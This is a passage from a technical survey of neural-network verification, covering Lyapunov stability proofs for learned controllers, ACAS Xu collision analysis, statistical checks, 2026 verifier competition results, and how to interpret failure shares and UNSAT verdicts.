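A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step. Let S be the set of states with V(x) < ρ, for some chosen limit ρ. The condition to prove is

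V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S,

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the system starts in S, V is still below ρ after one step, so the new state is also in S. The condition then applies to the next step, and so on without end. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, which shrinks towards zero. Provided that V is continuous and S is bounded, the state must approach the target, the only place where V is zero.

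For the vehicle, V(x) = x² works with ρ = 0.81, which makes S the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. Each step multiplies V by (0.5 + 0.5x²)², which is at most 0.82 in this interval, so the condition holds with κ = 0.18. The proof involves only one step, but it covers every start in S for unlimited time.

A verifier can check the condition with bound propagation and branch and bound. It treats the controller, the equations of motion and V as one function whose input is the state, usually 2 to 12 numbers. If it finds a state where V rises, this V does not prove stability, but the controller may still be stable, because a different V might satisfy the condition.

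### Training a controller together with its proof

For most nonlinear systems there is no formula for V, so researchers train a network to represent it, often together with the controller:

1. Train the controller and V on sampled states to reduce violations of the condition.
2. Search for states where V fails to decrease.
3. Add these states to the training data and train again.
4. When the search finds no more violations, try to prove the condition with a verifier.

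*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used the same solver, dReal, for both the search and the proof. dReal is reliable when it reports that no violation exists, but some of the violations it reports may be false alarms. For a pendulum, training took 26 seconds and the solver took 0.6 seconds. For a two-link balancing robot, training took 100 minutes and the solver took 7.6 minutes. The regions were three to six times as large as those of standard linear controllers. For two of the four systems, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal.

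In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) later pointed out a more serious fault. The controllers of Chang and colleagues did not necessarily hold the system still at the target. A system that drifts away from its target cannot converge to it, so the guarantee was unsound.

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) built this requirement into the controller's formula. They also replaced the solver in step 2 with projected gradient descent (the search method from the previous section) and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training.

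Their other change concerned the region. Verifiers usually check boxes, but the shape of S depends on V. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout a box and then looked for the largest suitable S inside it. The vehicle cannot meet this requirement on a box from −1.2 to 1.2, because V rises beyond 1. Yang and colleagues instead required that, for every x in the box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls sufficiently and the next state is still in the box. The vehicle meets this requirement with ρ = 0.81. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the search always found violations of the old requirement, but training with the new one led to a proof.

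The proofs took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They took 8.9 hours for a harder version in which the quadrotor had only six distance measurements from a laser sensor and used a second network to estimate its state.

### How far the proofs reach

Li and colleagues used simulation to enlarge the region. They began with a small training box, simulated runs from inside it, and expanded the box to include the furthest states that successful runs visited. A second stage removed violations of the Lyapunov condition. They then checked the results with simulated runs from random starts, a directed search for violations, and a proof.

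| System | State variables | Size of region relative to the best earlier method | Strongest check passed | Time for full proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 6 times | proof | 3.6 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 330 times | proof | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 150,000 times | directed search | – |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no earlier result | simulated runs | – |

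dReal took about 25 minutes to do for the pendulum what α,β-CROWN did in 3.6 seconds, and returned no answer for the cart. For the six-variable quadrotor, a run of 58 hours proved only that the state never leaves a certain inner region after entering it. This does not show that the quadrotor reaches its target.

As the number of variables grows, the proofs therefore cover less of the region from which the sampled runs converged. They cover nearly all of it with two or four variables, only the inner part with six, and none of it with twelve. The runs start inside the region that V marks out, so they do not show how far the true region of attraction extends beyond it.

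The three checks can give different results for the same controller. After only the first training stage, all the controllers for the cart and the six-variable quadrotor passed the simulated runs, but none passed the directed search. For the twelve-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs all converged, but long searches could still find states where V rises. Based on those runs, the probability of failure from a random start in the region is below about 3 in a million, at 95% confidence. The states where V rises may be due to faults in V rather than in the controller, so they don't show that any flight would fail.

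Several methods from 2026 make proofs faster. Training can directly improve the bounds from α,β-CROWN because they change smoothly enough with the network's weights. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times as fast to verify as one trained on counterexamples. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a program that verifies Lyapunov functions built from ReLU networks by listing their linear pieces and checking each one separately. On valid Lyapunov functions, the program finished in seconds, while α,β-CROWN reached the one-hour time limit.

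The number of state variables is still the main obstacle to formal proof. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) reports only numerical evidence for its high-dimensional tests, because such systems are still difficult to verify with either dReal or α,β-CROWN.

### The zone around the target

Most of these proofs leave out a small zone around the target. V is zero at the target and cannot fall further, and near the target it falls very little at each step. When the vehicle is 1 centimetre from the centre, one step lowers V by only 0.000075, so a bound with an error even slightly larger than that cannot prove that V falls. If V is a network whose lowest point is not exactly at the target, there are also nearby states from which V does not fall.

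Chang and colleagues left a ball around the target out of their proof. They set its radius at 0.2 for the pendulum, whose proved region had a radius of 6, and at 0.1 for the two-link robot, whose region had a radius of only 0.5. The ball was therefore a much larger share of the robot's region. They consider disturbances of this size physically insignificant, but the proof does not show that the state settles at the target once it enters the ball.

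Li and colleagues (2025) instead left out the states where V is below a small value c. Their systems move continuously, so a run could leave this zone only if V rose through c. The verifier proves that V falls wherever it equals c, and a second condition prevents escape through the sides of the box. Every run from the larger region therefore enters the zone in finite time and stays there. If the vehicle's zone extended 1 centimetre to each side of the lane's centre, this would be enough for lane keeping, even without convergence to the exact centre.

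### The model and the real system

A Lyapunov proof depends on the equations of motion as well as on the network. If engineers do not know the equations, they can first train a separate network to predict the next state. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) does this, then trains the controller and the Lyapunov function V on the learned model. The proof applies to the real system only if the model's error has a known limit at every state in the region.

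Suppose the vehicle's true next position can differ from g(x) by up to 1 centimetre. From any start within 0.9 metres, the vehicle still approaches the centre, but it may stop about 2 centimetres away, where each step halves the distance to 1 centimetre and the error adds 1 centimetre back. With an error of up to 20 centimetres, the vehicle is not guaranteed to stay in the lane even if it starts at the centre, because every error could push it to the right.

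To find this limit on the error, engineers need test data and also need to know how quickly the real system's behaviour can change from one state to another. Once they have the limit, they can add the error to the verifier's inputs as a disturbance. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a condition under which the state stays inside the region for every disturbance up to a stated size.

### Collision avoidance over a whole encounter

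In collision avoidance, checking single decisions can miss problems. Current verifiers can prove or disprove every property that the competition sets for the ACAS Xu networks, but each property concerns a single piece of advice. A typical property requires the network to command a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

A network can satisfy this property every second and still let the aircraft collide. If it commands a left turn for one second and an equal right turn for the next, the aircraft returns to its original heading and flies almost straight at the intruder. The Lyapunov condition also concerns a single step, but it guarantees that the next state is again in the set where the condition holds, so it applies at every later step too. Requiring the network to command a turn does not restrict where the two aircraft will be a second later in this way.

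Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whole encounters between two aircraft. The system chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Once a second, the chosen network advises no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft were less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally at the same altitude.

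They worked backwards from the collisions, first dividing all possible collision states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see which of those states would have produced the advice that led to the collision. It discarded the others and repeated the step. If it reached a state in which the aircraft were still more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, it had found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. The program rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before each network run so that the number of runs would be finite.

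The program found collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was too slow to escape a fast intruder even though it turned as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. A third collision followed a sudden change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network.

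Random simulation found such cases much less often. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches in which the altitude difference shrank over time. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each and the others averaged 0.07, so most of the others had none. A batch with no collisions puts the collision probability for randomly drawn encounters below about 2 in a million. In the simulated same-altitude collisions, the aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward method found a collision at 882 feet per second.

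Bak and Tran could prove safety for a narrower range of conditions, in which the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to a system that includes the rounding step, which engineers could add to the real one. It also covers the aircraft's positions only once a second. Two aircraft that approach each other at a combined 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot collision circle between two checks, so a full proof would have to cover the time in between.

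### Statistical checks of simulated runs

When engineers cannot prove stability, they can treat each simulated run as one random sample and use the bounds from the section on sampling. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) made this check part of training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They began with a simple linear controller and a region that a Lyapunov function certifies for a linear model of the system. They then trained a neural controller on simulated runs from this region and tested it on new runs, each starting at a random state and lasting a fixed number of steps. A run failed if the system broke a safety limit, such as a maximum tilt, or performed worse than a stated minimum. They added failed runs to the training data. When a controller passed, they enlarged the region and repeated the process.

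Passing required 99% confidence that at most 1% of a controller's random runs fail, and 459 runs without a failure are enough to establish this. The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the certified one for a cart with a pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. If these are ratios of volume, both mean an average increase of about 57% in each dimension, because volume grows much faster with size in the quadrotor's twelve dimensions than in the cart's four. The ratios also compare different controllers, so they do not measure how much of one controller's safe region a proof would miss.

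The test did distinguish between controllers. Four controllers trained by standard reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error, failed in 5% to 48% of runs on the original quadrotor region, although all four had reached stable performance in training.

Curcio and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor with a powerful fan blowing at it. The linear controller failed, and its Lyapunov proof did not cover this case because it assumed a linear model without disturbances. Both neural controllers completed the course. The one trained with random noise in its measurements and commands flew more smoothly and followed the course more closely.

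Statistical checks depend on the simulator in the same way. Two neural controllers from the first training stage passed the check on the original region, but neither could complete the quadrotor's course in a more detailed simulator.

*SCORE* (2026) applies a statistical method to the Lyapunov condition itself. It searches for the states where V comes closest to rising and uses extreme value theory to estimate how much worse the unseen states could be. It handled a system with 500 state variables in under ten minutes, whereas methods that combine neural networks with SMT solvers handled only two variables. However, the large system was linear, and the stability of a linear system can be determined exactly from its eigenvalues, so the result is weak evidence about nonlinear systems of that size.

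## What share of stability properties fails

Engineers usually check a stability property at hundreds or thousands of test points, and some of the checks may end without a verdict. The share of properties that fail then lies between two limits:

share refuted ≤ failing share ≤ 1 − share proved.

The lower limit holds because every counterexample shows a real failure, and the upper limit holds because a property with a sound proof cannot fail. The difference between the limits is the share of properties with neither a counterexample nor a proof. Any mix of search, sampling and proof can be used to calculate both limits.

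Gradient search and CROWN alone settle nearly all the points for the Airbus stress networks in the section on searching and proving. For the network trained for 2 epochs, gradient search refutes stability at 442 of 1,000 points and CROWN proves it at 554, so the failing share is between 44.2% and 44.6%. For the network trained for 500 epochs, the share is between 44.8% and 47.1%. The exact solver showed that the true share is at the lower limit for both networks.

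The limits can be much further apart. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran eight complete verifiers on published image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier and up to an hour per property. Each pixel could change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 255 steps in brightness. The table shows the results for 50 ReLU networks, of which 25 classify handwritten digits and 25 classify small colour photographs.

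| Images | Verifiers run on | Refuted | Proved | Undecided | Failing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ordinary processors | 169 | 1,744 | 587 | 6.8%–30.2% |
| Digits | graphics processors | 128 | 2,180 | 192 | 5.1%–12.8% |
| Photographs | ordinary processors | 946 | 26 | 1,528 | 37.8%–99.0% |
| Photographs | graphics processors | 2,262 | 102 | 136 | 90.5%–95.9% |

Both groups of verifiers worked on the same properties, so the better limits from each can be combined. For the digits, this puts the share that fails between 6.8% and 12.8%. Leaving out the undecided properties would be misleading, because the result would depend on which verifiers were used. Of the digit properties that the first group settled, 8.8% failed, compared with 5.5% for the second group, although the networks and images were the same. Undecided properties are also not always hard. On the photographs, the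 verifiers for ordinary processors mostly stopped with software errors related to the structure of the network.

The limits also depend on correct verdicts. When verifiers disagreed, König counted the property as proved, because some verifiers return no counterexample by default. If any of those properties fail, the upper limits in the table are too low.

The upper and lower limits on the failing share can contradict each other. In the 2026 competition for verifiers, α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 properties in a set of 50 cruise-control properties, and two other programs each received credit for finding 17 violations. The proofs imply that at most 32% of the properties fail, but the violations imply that at least 34% do, so at least one property received both verdicts. The likely cause is rounding error, because Ladner and colleagues still gave points for counterexamples that missed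 an output constraint by a tiny margin.

### Failure shares in different studies

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two Boeing networks with Venus, an exact verifier. The first is an image classifier that labels an obstacle as a vehicle, a person or something new. It has about 100,000 neurons and 195,075 inputs. They tested it on 20 images that it classified correctly, with a limit of two hours per image.

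The second network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It estimates the probability of a collision from the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. If the estimate exceeds 0.75, the aircraft abandons the landing. Kouvaros and colleagues took 50 simulated states that led to a collision and 50 that did not. The network had classified all 100 correctly. The property required the estimate to stay on the same side of 0.75 when the state was perturbed. It held for all 50 safe states at every perturbation size they tried. The table gives the results for the images and the collision states.

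| Boeing network | Largest change to each input | Refuted | Proved | Undecided | Failing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.0001 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Image classifier | 0.001 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 10%–70% |
| Image classifier | 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 50%–100% |
| Landing, collision states | 0.05 to 0.5 | 2 | 48 | 0 | 4% |
| Landing, collision states | 1 | 3 | 47 | 0 | 6% |
| Landing, collision states | 1.5 | 5 | 45 | 0 | 10% |

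A failure in a collision state means a wrong reading could suppress the warning. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that some of these failures are less worrying, because a large change to the inputs may describe a different situation, in which no collision would happen and a low estimate is right.

They also changed one input at a time, by up to 1. Changing the other vehicle's speed produced failures in 3 of 50 collision states, and changing any other single input produced one failure. If these were the same 50 states as before, changing the speed alone accounts for all three failures in the table.

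The 2026 competition report includes data on whole test sets as well as on selected problems. One photograph classifier, trained to withstand pixel changes of 8/255, correctly labeled 57.2% of 10,000 test images. α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5% of the 10,000 were both correctly labeled and stable, and that 20.4% were correctly labeled but unstable. It ran out of time on the other 1.3%. The failing share of correctly labeled images is therefore between about 36% and 38%, depending on how many of the unresolved images are unstable.

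| Network | Permitted input change | Output requirement | Unit counted | Failing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus stress network, 2 epochs | 5% of each load | all 81 stresses within 5%, or within 1 if the stress is at most 10 | test point | 44.2% |
| Boeing image classifier | 0.001 per pixel value | same label | correctly classified image | 10%–70% |
| Boeing landing network | 1 per input | collision estimate at least 0.75 | correctly judged collision state | 6% |
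| 25 digit classifiers | 0.012 per pixel | same class | pair of network and image | 6.8%–12.8% |
| 25 photograph classifiers | 0.012 per pixel | same class | pair of network and image | 90.5%–95.9% |
| Photograph classifier trained for 2/255 | 0.008 per pixel | correct class | correctly classified image | 13.1%–20.9% |
| Photograph classifier trained for 8/255 | 0.031 per pixel | correct class | correctly classified image | 35.6%–37.9% |

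Of the 500 collision-detection properties in the section on sampling, 172 were violated, or 34%. These percentages can't be used to rank the networks, because almost every row uses a different perturbation, requirement and unit. The fairest comparison is between the two groups of 25 classifiers, which were tested with the same perturbation. The photograph classifiers failed at least seven times as often as the digit classifiers. Some of this gap may come from images that the networks misclassify before any change, since König drew the images from the whole dataset.

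### The 2026 competition counts

The competition covers far more networks than any of these studies. The table gives the verdicts of α,β-CROWN, the winning program. The last six rows come from a second track that fewer teams voted for.

| Set of properties | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Networks rewritten to make proofs harder | 96 | 24 | 0 |
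| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Lyapunov functions for a quadrotor | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictions | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Database and video-streaming predictions | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 418 | 662 | 0 |
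| Malware classifiers | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Image classifiers with short time limits (CORA) | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Digits with learned distortions | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classifiers trained for easier proofs | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Residual networks, 100 classes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, 200 classes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 18 | 0 | 0 |
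| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detector (YOLO) | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image generators | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Encoded 3-SAT problems | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Networks with hidden counterexamples (SoundnessBench) | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign detector (CCTSDB) | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace image network | 0 | 6 | 0 |
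| ACAS Xu, isomorphic networks | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, monotonicity | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Smart Turn | 0 | 50 | 0 |

(The undecided SoundnessBench property is one where the organisers penalised the program's answer.)

In the main track, α,β-CROWN refuted 1,182 of 3,373 properties, or 35%. More than half of these violations come from the sentence classifiers, and without that set the share falls to 23%. Neither figure estimates how often deployed networks fail, because the designers chose most of the properties to test verifiers, and many of the properties do not concern stability.

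Removing easy properties, as the designers of the vision-transformer set did, can considerably distort the share that fails. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, simple bounds prove the network stable on 600, a search finds counterexamples for 300, and 5 of the other 100 fail. In a test set made from those 100, 5% fail, although the network fails on 30.5% of all the images.

In other sets, the designers largely decided the share in advance. Half of the 3-SAT problems have a solution by construction, and SoundnessBench's designers planted its counterexamples. For the residual networks with 100 classes, the designers kept about 18% of properties with known counterexamples to expose unsound verifiers. For the power-grid networks, the designers adjusted the perturbation and the tolerance according to whether a simple search could easily find a violation.

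The set of classifiers trained for easier proofs over-represents slow cases. In an earlier run, α,β-CROWN took between 100 and 1,000 seconds on three in ten of the set's properties, and more than 1,000 seconds on another three in ten. In the competition, 37% of the set remained undecided, whereas only 5% of properties had timed out on the full test sets.

The 1,080 properties for the sentence classifiers come closer to a random sample, because their designers drew them at random from a larger collection. However, the 61% failure rate is for boxes of numbers around reworded sentences, and a counterexample in such a box may not correspond to any sentence.

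The failing share can change from year to year even for a set with the same name. In the Collins bearing-life set, 74% of the 62 properties failed in 2022, but only 17 of 62 (27%) failed in 2026. The most likely reason is a different selection of test points, which the program that generates the properties picks at random.

### Perturbation size and tolerance

A larger region around a test point contains every smaller one, so a counterexample in the small region also refutes the property on the large one. The failing share therefore cannot decrease as the permitted change grows. In the Boeing results, the failing share for the image classifier rises from 0% to at least 50% when the permitted change grows a hundredfold. For the landing network, it stays at 4% while the change grows tenfold, then rises to 10%. The two states that fail even at 0.05 probably had estimates only just above 0.75.

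Engineers can use the same fact to save work. A proof at 0.01 also covers 0.001, and a counterexample at 0.001 shows that the property fails at every larger size.

The share can also change abruptly with the tolerance. The small network from earlier sections, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), has slope 1 from −1 to 0 and is flat to the right of 0. If the test points are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and x can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the output changes by at most 0.1, and a change of 0.1 is possible at every point left of zero. The property therefore holds at every test point with a tolerance of 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.09, it fails wherever x is below 0.01, which is 51% of the points. Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 only raises the share to 55%.

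The Airbus property may be close to such a jump, because Ducoffe and colleagues allow the larger stresses to change by at most 5%, the same limit as for the loads. The Boeing landing property is much looser for most states. An estimate of 0.05 in a safe state can rise to 0.74 without counting as a failure, which helps to explain why none of the safe states failed.

### Training and counting rules

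Training for stability can considerably lower the share of properties that fail. The photograph classifier trained for perturbations of 8/255 failed on 36% to 38% of its correctly classified images, while König's photograph classifiers failed on more than 90% of images at less than half that perturbation. The comparison gives only a rough measure of the effect, because the architectures differ and some of König's networks were also trained against attacks.

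The competition's safety certificates offer a closer comparison, but they cover only 12 networks. For each control task, the designers supplied one network from before fine-tuning and one from after it. Six networks satisfied their property and six violated it. This is the split one would expect if every network failed before fine-tuning and passed after it, but the published totals do not show which networks passed.

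The choice of what to count can matter as much as the network. At Airbus, a test point fails if any of its 81 stresses leaves its band. If each stress failed at 0.7% of points, independently of the others, the share of points with at least one failure would be

1 − 0.993^81 ≈ 43%.

With a failure rate of 0.7% per stress, the share of points that fail under at least one of the 81 stresses could range from 0.7%, if the failures always occurred at the same points, to about 57% (81 × 0.7%), if no two occurred at the same point. The observed 44.2% is therefore compatible with a very low failure rate per stress. The 442 failing points require at least 442 violations among the 81,000 pairs of point and stress, or about 0.5%.

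Ducoffe and colleagues also report results per attack, with 2,000 attempts per stress because they count each of the 1,000 points once upwards and once downwards. If attacks can push a stress out of its band at 100 points, but only upwards, the success rate is 5% per attempt and 10% per point. A quoted rate is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two it is.

The failing share also depends on whether misclassified images count as failures. For the classifier trained for 8/255, the share is 36% to 38% among correctly classified images, and 63% to 65% if misclassified images count as failures too.

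### From tested points to new ones

A proof or counterexample settles the property at one test point. To estimate the failing share among new points, engineers treat the test points as a random sample. If a share s of N independent points fails, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/N).

The 442 failures in 1,000 points give a failure rate of 44.2% ± 3.1 percentage points. The 0.6-point difference between the two Airbus networks is well within that margin.

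When some points remain undecided, one can subtract the margin from the lower limit and add it to the upper one. With only search and CROWN, the network trained for 500 epochs had limits of 44.8% and 47.1%, so its failing share among new points is probably between 41.7% and 50.2%. More computing time would narrow the gap between the limits, but reducing the sampling error would require more test points.

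If a verifier proves the property at all 1,000 points, the 3/N rule from the section on sampling applies, with points in place of perturbed inputs. At 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of new points are unstable. Smaller samples give much looser limits. All 20 Boeing images were stable at the smallest perturbation, but up to 14% of new images could still be unstable at that size. For the 50 safe landing states, the limit is about 6%.

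These calculations assume that the tested points are independent and that new points come from the same distribution. Ducoffe and colleagues chose points that represent the operating domain, which supports the assumption about distribution. The 45 properties in the competition's traffic-sign set are not independent, because they come from three images for each of three networks, with each image tested at five perturbation sizes. The effective sample is nine images, so a margin of error based on 45 would be too small.

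The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of cases. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 safe states and 50 collision states, and at the largest perturbation 5 failed, all of them collision states. This is 5% of the sample but 10% of the collision states, and the 10% is more useful for judging missed warnings. If only one approach in 1,000 led towards a collision, the same failure rates would mean failures in 0.001 × 10%, or 0.01%, of all approaches.

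### The violation probability around one point

The failing share is the fraction of test points that count as failures. A point counts as a failure even if only one in a billion of the inputs around it violates the property, so the share does not show how likely a violation is around a point.

Suppose half of network A's test points fail, but only a billionth of the region around each failing point violates the property. For network B, only 1% of points fail, but half of the region around each failing point violates it. If perturbations are uniformly random, a violation is ten million times more likely for B (0.005) than for A (0.5 × 10^−9). An adversary who can choose the perturbation, however, would succeed at half of A's points and only 1% of B's.

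The two quantities are easy to confuse when a study reports a percentage of verifier runs. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested a network that parks a simulated car using laser distance measurements. They used the verifier Marabou to check whether the network would choose certain dangerous actions in three recorded scenes. It never did with the original measurements. For each test, they then checked 1,000 copies of the measurements with random noise added. In one test, the network accelerated hard to the left, towards a parked car, in 11% of the copies.

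That 11% estimates the probability of a violation in one scene, with a margin of about 2 percentage points. It does not mean that 11% of parking scenes are unstable. Each noisy copy had fixed measurements instead of a range, so checking it with Marabou gave no more information than running the network once.

Stronger noise also had a different effect from a larger region. In most of the tests, violations became more common as the noise grew and then rarer, because the car increasingly stayed where it was. The probability of a violation can fall because strong noise produces different inputs from weak noise. Expanding the permitted region cannot reduce the share of properties that fail, since the larger region still contains all the earlier counterexamples.

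## What an unsatisfiable result establishes

In the notation of *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025), an UNSAT answer means that no input in the region P gives an output in the forbidden set Q. Here the network f is a function on real numbers, and an engineer defines P and Q. The result supports a conclusion about a real system only if P contains the disturbances the system will meet, Q contains every output the requirement forbids, the deployed program computes f closely enough, and the verifier made no mistake.

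### The region and the real disturbances

The satellite study from the first section shows how hard it can be to find the right region. Longuet and colleagues, at Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, studied whether noise in a satellite's measurements could change the diagnosis of its reaction wheels. The measurements are time series of a wheel's spin rate and friction torque, but the neural networks never receive these series. Another program finds the moments when the friction changes abruptly, fits a simple friction model between them, and collects the sizes of the changes in two histograms. One network uses the first histogram to detect type C anomalies, and the other uses the second to detect type D.

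A proof of stability under measurement noise would need the set of all histograms that the noisy series can produce. Longuet and colleagues could not compute this set, because the processing program is written in Python and its mathematics is too complex for the formal tools they knew. They built a substitute from sampled runs:

1. Add noise of a chosen type and strength to a time series, and repeat this to get 10 noisy versions.
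2. Compute the histogram of each version.
3. Take the lowest and highest value of each histogram bin as the limits of a box.
4. Ask the verifier Marabou whether any histogram in the box gets a different label from the original.

An UNSAT answer proves the property for every input in the box, but Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that the box neither contains the true set nor lies inside it. The box is built from ten noisy runs, and an eleventh can fall outside it. If a bin's value varies continuously from run to run, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to have the highest value, and each is equally likely to have the lowest. The eleventh run therefore falls outside the range of the first ten with probability 2/11, or 18%, for that bin alone. Ties reduce this probability, and bins that stay empty in every run produce many ties. Longuet and colleagues settled on 10 runs because the box changed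 little with more, and they judged it a rather good approximation.

The box also contains histograms that no time series can produce. For example, the relative frequencies in a histogram must add up to 1, but the box lets each bin vary separately. Marabou may therefore return a counterexample that could never occur. The share of series with a proof can be too high because the box is too small in some places, or too low because it is too large in others.

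With this reservation, the networks responded very differently to different disturbances:

| Change to the measurements | Result |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | much more stable than under the other two kinds of noise at similar strength |
| Gaussian noise | less stable, with more anomalies that the network could miss |
| Poisson noise | least stable; under strong noise, the network could miss up to 100% of anomalies |
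| Slow drift, as from a degrading sensor | little effect |
| Missing data, from 0.1% to 50% of points | little effect for most classes |
| Scaling of the whole signal | strong effect above 2%, mostly on the urgency level |

Longuet and colleagues also looked for regions that do not depend on sampled noise. They described the typical shape of a class's histograms with a few constraints, such as upper limits for each bin and a range for the weighted sum of the bins, and proved that every histogram that meets the constraints gets that class's label. This worked for the absence of anomaly C and for its lowest and highest urgency levels, but they found no suitable constraints for the middle level or for anomaly D. The constraints left out 11% of the dataset's histograms for the lowest level and none for the highest. These proofs cover a noisy series only if its histogram still meets the constraints.

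To cover the whole operating domain, engineers often use a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a talk from Collins Aerospace, Liu points out that this treats the inputs as independent, although sensor readings are often strongly correlated. The verifier may then return counterexamples that lie outside the operating domain and are meaningless for certification.

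Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 and never differ by more than 0.1. The possible pairs of readings fill only 19% of the unit square. A verifier that works on the whole square has to prove the property for the other 81% as well, and may fail there.

Liu proposes the convex hull of the data instead, the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. Every point in it is a weighted average of data points, with weights that are at least zero and add up to 1. These are linear constraints, and Liu reports that current verifiers can handle such regions directly. For the two sensors, the hull of a large dataset would closely match the 19% band.

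The box contains the hull, so a proof over the hull is weaker, and new data are at least as likely to fall outside the hull as outside the box. For example, if one sensor fails and always reads zero, the pair of readings can leave the hull but stay inside the box. Engineers therefore have to decide whether the operating domain includes such faults before they choose the shape.

Some regions describe a real disturbance accurately but cover very little of it. Ladner and colleagues describe one set of properties in the 2026 verification competition whose designers used a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to compute how each pixel changes when a camera moves. α,β-CROWN proved nearly all of the properties, but the permitted movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The camera of a moving robot will usually shift much further.

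In another set, the disturbed images come from a second neural network trained to shear pictures of handwritten digits. The verifier checks all the images that this network can produce within certain limits. Proofs for this set cover real sheared digits only if the second network reproduces them accurately.

### The formula and the requirement

If no input satisfies the input constraints, the verifier returns UNSAT for any forbidden output, because there is no input that could violate the property. Suppose an engineer checking the small network from the earlier sections swaps the two limits and writes x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ −0.5. No x meets both conditions, so the verifier would return UNSAT even for a query meant to prove that the network's output is always above 1,000. To detect this mistake, the engineer can remove the output condition and run the query again. The result should then be SAT, because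 any point in the region satisfies the remaining constraints. This check is most useful when the region has many constraints, as with a convex hull, since a contradiction among them is hard to see.

A region can also be far smaller than intended. Engineers usually rescale inputs before they train a network, for example by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If a load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a value of 102 becomes 0.1. Letting the rescaled value vary by 5% allows a change of 0.005, which is a change of only 0.1 in the original load. The intended 5% of 102 is 5.1, so the region is 51 times too narrow, and the proof covers only a small fraction of the inputs in the requirement.

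The output condition can also be too weak. If a bearing-life estimator can only return values between 0 and 1,000 hours, every such network satisfies a tolerance of 1,000 hours. Engineers can test for this by checking whether a deliberately bad network also passes.

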